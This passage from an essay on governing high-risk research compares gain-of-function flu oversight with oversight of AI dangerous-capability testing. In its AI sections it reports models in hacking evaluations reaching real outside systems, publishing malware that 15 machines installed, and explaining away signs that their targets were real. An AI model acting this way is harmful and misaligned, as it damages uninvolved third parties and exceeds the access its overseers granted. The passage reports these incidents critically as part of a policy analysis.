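| Virus suits ferrets better than people | Divide by 2 | Nobody can know this before doing the experiment |

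The first four rows give a chance of infection of about one in 10 million per worker per year. The last three reduce the chance that an infected worker passes the virus on from 5–60% to between 2.5 and 30 in a million. For a facility with ten workers, the result is less than one escape every 33 billion years. Fouchier pointed out that the Earth is about 5 billion years old. His critics' lowest estimate of the risk is more than 3 million times higher.

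Fouchier was right that an average for American laboratories is a poor guide to a purpose-built one. But he multiplied the safeguards together as if they would fail independently, and a single mistake can defeat several of them. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure, for example, won't take an antiviral drug or be quarantined. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff moved dangerous material out of containment, believing it was harmless. Glove boxes in the original laboratory can't protect people who then handle the material in another one.

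The last row also creates a difficulty for Fouchier's side. If a virus adapted to ferrets spreads poorly among people, the work is safer than it looks, but the mutations it identifies are also a poor guide to which wild viruses threaten people. Identifying those viruses was a main reason for the work. Fouchier, who had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", replied that animal results always need careful checking before anyone applies them to humans. That is fair, but it makes both the danger and the benefit smaller than he had first suggested.

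In a later study, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such American research at 0.002% to 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated 0.01% to 0.1% for a single laboratory.

### Deciding when the experts are this far apart

Suppose a committee gives Fouchier's estimate a 99% chance of being right and gives the remaining 1% to his critics' lowest figure, 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year. The expected toll is then about 20 deaths per laboratory-year, nearly all of it from the estimate the committee thinks is probably wrong. No ethics board would approve a trial that it expected to kill 20 bystanders a year.

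A virologist could reply that this reasoning lets anyone block any experiment by announcing a large enough number. That objection has some force, so a committee needs to examine the evidence behind each estimate. An estimate that two epidemiologists based on official accident reports deserves more than 1% weight. The virologist could also ask the committee to treat benefits the same way. Natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. If one kills a million people on average (an invented figure), that is about 33,000 deaths a year, and research that reduced the toll by a tenth of one percent would save 33 lives a year.

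The minimal-risk test doesn't help here. At the low end of the range, an expected 2,000 deaths a year spread over 7 billion people is a yearly risk of one in 3.5 million for each person. That is far below the risk of daily life, so a board that looked at one person at a time could call the experiment minimal risk. At the top of the range, the yearly risk is one in 5,000, about twice an American's chance of dying on the road. Whether the experiment passed would therefore depend on which disputed estimate the board believed, and an experiment that could kill 17 million people at once would pass if the board used the low one.

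The impracticability test has two parts. The first is whether getting consent is impracticable, and every experiment would pass it because nobody can ask 7 billion people. The second is whether a less intrusive method would do, which here means a safer experiment, and a committee can judge that much better than it can judge the chance of an escape. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, take the requirement to use a safer method from the Nuremberg Code, under which researchers may risk human life only for benefits they cannot get by safer means. For instance, a laboratory can study single viral proteins, which infect nobody. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that money spent on a dangerous experiment cannot go to surveillance or vaccines, so a fair comparison weighs the experiment against the next best use of its budget.

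Such a test would not rule out all of this research. Even these critics accept that proving H5N1 can become contagious in ferrets required making a virus that was. But the committee would then have to ask what the proof was for, and the critics saw no sign that it changed how any government prepared for a pandemic.

### American review since the pause

About 18 NIH projects may have fallen under the 2014 pause. In December 2017 the government lifted it and set up a panel of health department officials to weigh the risks and benefits of proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens. This was close to an exemption committee for third-party risk. By 2021 the panel had examined only three projects, including Kawaoka's and Fouchier's ferret work, which it let resume. The department did not disclose the panel's reasoning, and Lipsitch and Inglesby protested this in The Washington Post in 2019.

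Three reviews in about four years don't necessarily mean that few scientists wanted to do such work, because the panel saw only what the agency funding the research chose to refer to it. A funder that likes a proposal has some reason to decide that it falls outside the definition. The Royal Free made the same kind of judgment about its own app.

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that would require researchers and their institutions to identify risky projects themselves and government departments to review the most dangerous. It was due to start on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that stopped federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, the kind that makes a pathogen more harmful, and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. They took more than fourteen months. Meanwhile NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them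 on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects will stay suspended for now, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese report on the dispute, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It bars federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or reviving an extinct one, if the result could seriously damage society. Research that only might produce such an outcome goes to a single independent review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days.

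The 2017 panel could decide that a dangerous experiment was worth doing, whereas the new body checks that a project does not cross a line the government has already drawn. In principle this is a better division of labour, because it leaves the government to decide the political question of how much danger to impose on everybody, and reviewers to decide technical questions such as whether a particular mutation makes a virus more transmissible. In practice reviewers still do some of the balancing, because a footnote requires them to weigh possible benefits for vaccines and drugs against the harm. Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter rules for more than a decade, said the policy could turn out both too lax and too strict.

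Microbiologists mainly object that the research being shut down is defined too broadly. The American Society for Microbiology said that stopping all of it would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. One of the society's officers would rather see money go to safer facilities and training.

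The new body does better on the legitimacy checklist than the old panel. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish its recommendations each year, leaving out security-sensitive details. It may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists state that their work is not covered. These audits are a good check on self-classification, and similar ones could help where hospitals decide for themselves that a data transfer counts as care. But the policy requires no lay members and gives the public no way to challenge a recommendation. The policy also rests on an executive order, so the next president could withdraw it, and Congress would have to act to cover research that takes no federal money.

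The policy's ban also leaves out purely computational work, including using software to design new pathogens, unless it involves a country or organisation the government has listed as a concern. The rules for pathogens therefore do not cover most of the questions about AI.

### AI tests that reached outside companies

AI developers test models for dangerous abilities before release to learn what safeguards each model needs. In a common hacking exercise, the developer hides a piece of information on another machine and tells the model to break in and find it.

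On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases from that search in which Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one case, 15 outside machines installed malicious software that a model had published.

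The owners of those systems had not consented and did not know anything had happened. The first of the four incidents happened in January. Anthropic began notifying the organisations in the first three cases on 27 July, and the two it initially reached had not noticed anything. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. It has given METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, wide access to investigate.

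A public body can make the same sort of mistake. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

A committee that only read the plans would probably have approved Anthropic's tests, because the plans described a simulation with no connection to the outside world. Finding the problem required checking the connection itself. Anthropic acknowledged that testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. An inspector who can test the systems directly is much better equipped to do this than an ethics board that only reads protocols.

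These harms also differ from a pandemic's because the victims were few, and the company could identify them and help them repair the damage. It owed them that help, as Feinberg's hiker owed the cabin's owner for the furniture, and arguably more, since no emergency like the hiker's blizzard had forced it to run the tests.

### Who decides about frontier AI

Developers mostly govern dangerous-capability research themselves. In 2024, for example, OpenAI gave a safety committee of its own board the power to delay releases. Such a committee knows the models well and can act in an afternoon, but it answers to the company that wants to release them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, one of whom said they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). That is one side of a dispute,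 and outsiders have no good way to find out who is right.

In September a coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate that government should set the safety standards and that independent audits should be compulsory (ARI, 2026). The White House has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Auditors hired by a developer may face the same pressure as the commercial ethics boards, whose clients can take their next study elsewhere.

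Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order a developer to reduce a risk, and take a model off the European market. But the Act generally doesn't cover research and testing that a developer does before putting a model on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. The drafters probably never considered whether a sealed test with an accidental internet connection meets that condition.

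Hashim and colleagues compare three American bills, none of which is law yet. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Decider | What it could do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety committee | Delay or stop a release | Answers to the developer |
| European Commission | Evaluate models and restrict their sale | Much testing before release falls outside the Act |
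| FRONTIER Act regulator | Arrange evaluations by independent organisations and block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act regulator | Refuse approval, without which a developer could not release an advanced model | A dangerous test can come before any release |
| SAFE AI Act regulator | Put government evaluators inside companies, test models before internal use, and limit how fast capabilities grow | Most powers would start only after 18 months |

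The SAFE AI Act fits the problem best, because the 2026 incidents all happened during testing and a licence to release a model would have come too late. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Unlike a consent waiver, liability gives outsiders a claim to payment that doesn't depend on a committee's goodwill. This works for a company whose database a model has entered, but it cannot work for a pandemic, since no developer could pay the damages and many of the claimants would be dead.

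It is unsettled who would carry out the evaluations. There are only about five leading developers, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that with so few, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. But the government would need enough staff to keep up with every release, and the developers are trying to hire the same skilled people.

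### Where the committee model breaks down

Some of the checklist's requirements are harder to meet for dangerous-capability research than for patient records, and better procedural rules would not change that.

The first difficulty is publishing reasons, since a committee that explains exactly why an experiment is too dangerous may be giving instructions to someone who wants to do it. The committee can still publish the question the researchers asked, the safer methods it considered and how its members voted, and let a second panel with security clearance read the rest. This arrangement protects against careless decisions but does less for members of the public, who have to trust the second panel instead of the first.

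Independent experts are scarce too, because the people who best understand how flu spreads between ferrets are those who do the experiments and those who compete with them for grants. Fouchier properly declared that he was active in the field and held a related patent, but he would still be a poor choice of judge. Courts have long handled this problem by hearing expert witnesses without giving them a vote.

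The hardest problem is that one country's committee can approve research that endangers people everywhere. Fouchier worked in Rotterdam on American money, and the Dutch government made him obtain an export licence before he could send his paper to an American journal. Two governments therefore had some say over an experiment that could have affected about two hundred countries. A lax English committee that releases patient records mainly harms patients in England, but a country that approves research on a dangerous virus exposes everybody, however careful the other committees are. By 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu modified to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. Suppose ten countries each have a good committee, with only a 10% chance of wrongly approving a given experiment.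 If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them approves it is 65%.

### Other bodies, and what a committee could still do

Under the main alternative, a legislature would decide how much risk researchers may impose on the public and which experiments to ban, since voters can remove legislators but not a panel of virologists. A licensing body would apply those limits, and its inspectors could enter a laboratory or data centre without warning and shut it down. Societies already regulate nuclear power in roughly this way, without asking people who live near a reactor to sign consent forms or having an ethics board waive their consent.

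The weakness of legislation is its bluntness, as the suspended tuberculosis projects show. A licensing body could correct that case by case, but it would depend heavily on the industry for knowledge, and regulators who meet with the same five companies every week may come to share their views.

Neither can bind a laboratory abroad, which is the argument for an international body. In 2014 there were no international rules for deciding whether such projects should go ahead, according to *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014). A treaty with inspections would have the best claim to decide for the farmer in Laos, if his government joined and had a real vote. But it would take years to agree, and the governments most able to do dangerous work might stay out. Setting conditions on funding is quicker. The 2026 American policy already requires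 foreign laboratories to meet American safety standards to receive federal funding, and several large funders acting together could insist on independent approval wherever the work takes place. Those conditions would not reach private companies, which pay for most frontier AI.

A defender of committees could reply that most dangerous-capability research carries little risk. Asking a model exam questions about biology on a machine with no network connection puts nobody outside the room at risk, and neither does a hacking exercise on a properly isolated copy of software. If the worst plausible harm is limited, and the people it might affect could be found, told and compensated, a committee can weigh it much as it weighs a records leak. It could approve types of test instead of single runs, as the Confidentiality Advisory Group does with its precedents, and require an inspection of the containment,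 a named person with the power to stop the test, insurance, and prompt notice to anyone affected.

That seems right, provided somebody other than the researcher decides which tests count as low-risk. The 2026 hacking exercises would have been put in that group. Anthropic wrote afterwards that a test with only fictional targets can look low-risk. An outside inspector could check a random share of the tests developers had classed as safe, much as the American pathogen body may audit a quarter of scientists' declarations. A developer whose sealed test turned out to have an open connection would lose the quicker route until the inspector had checked its other tests.
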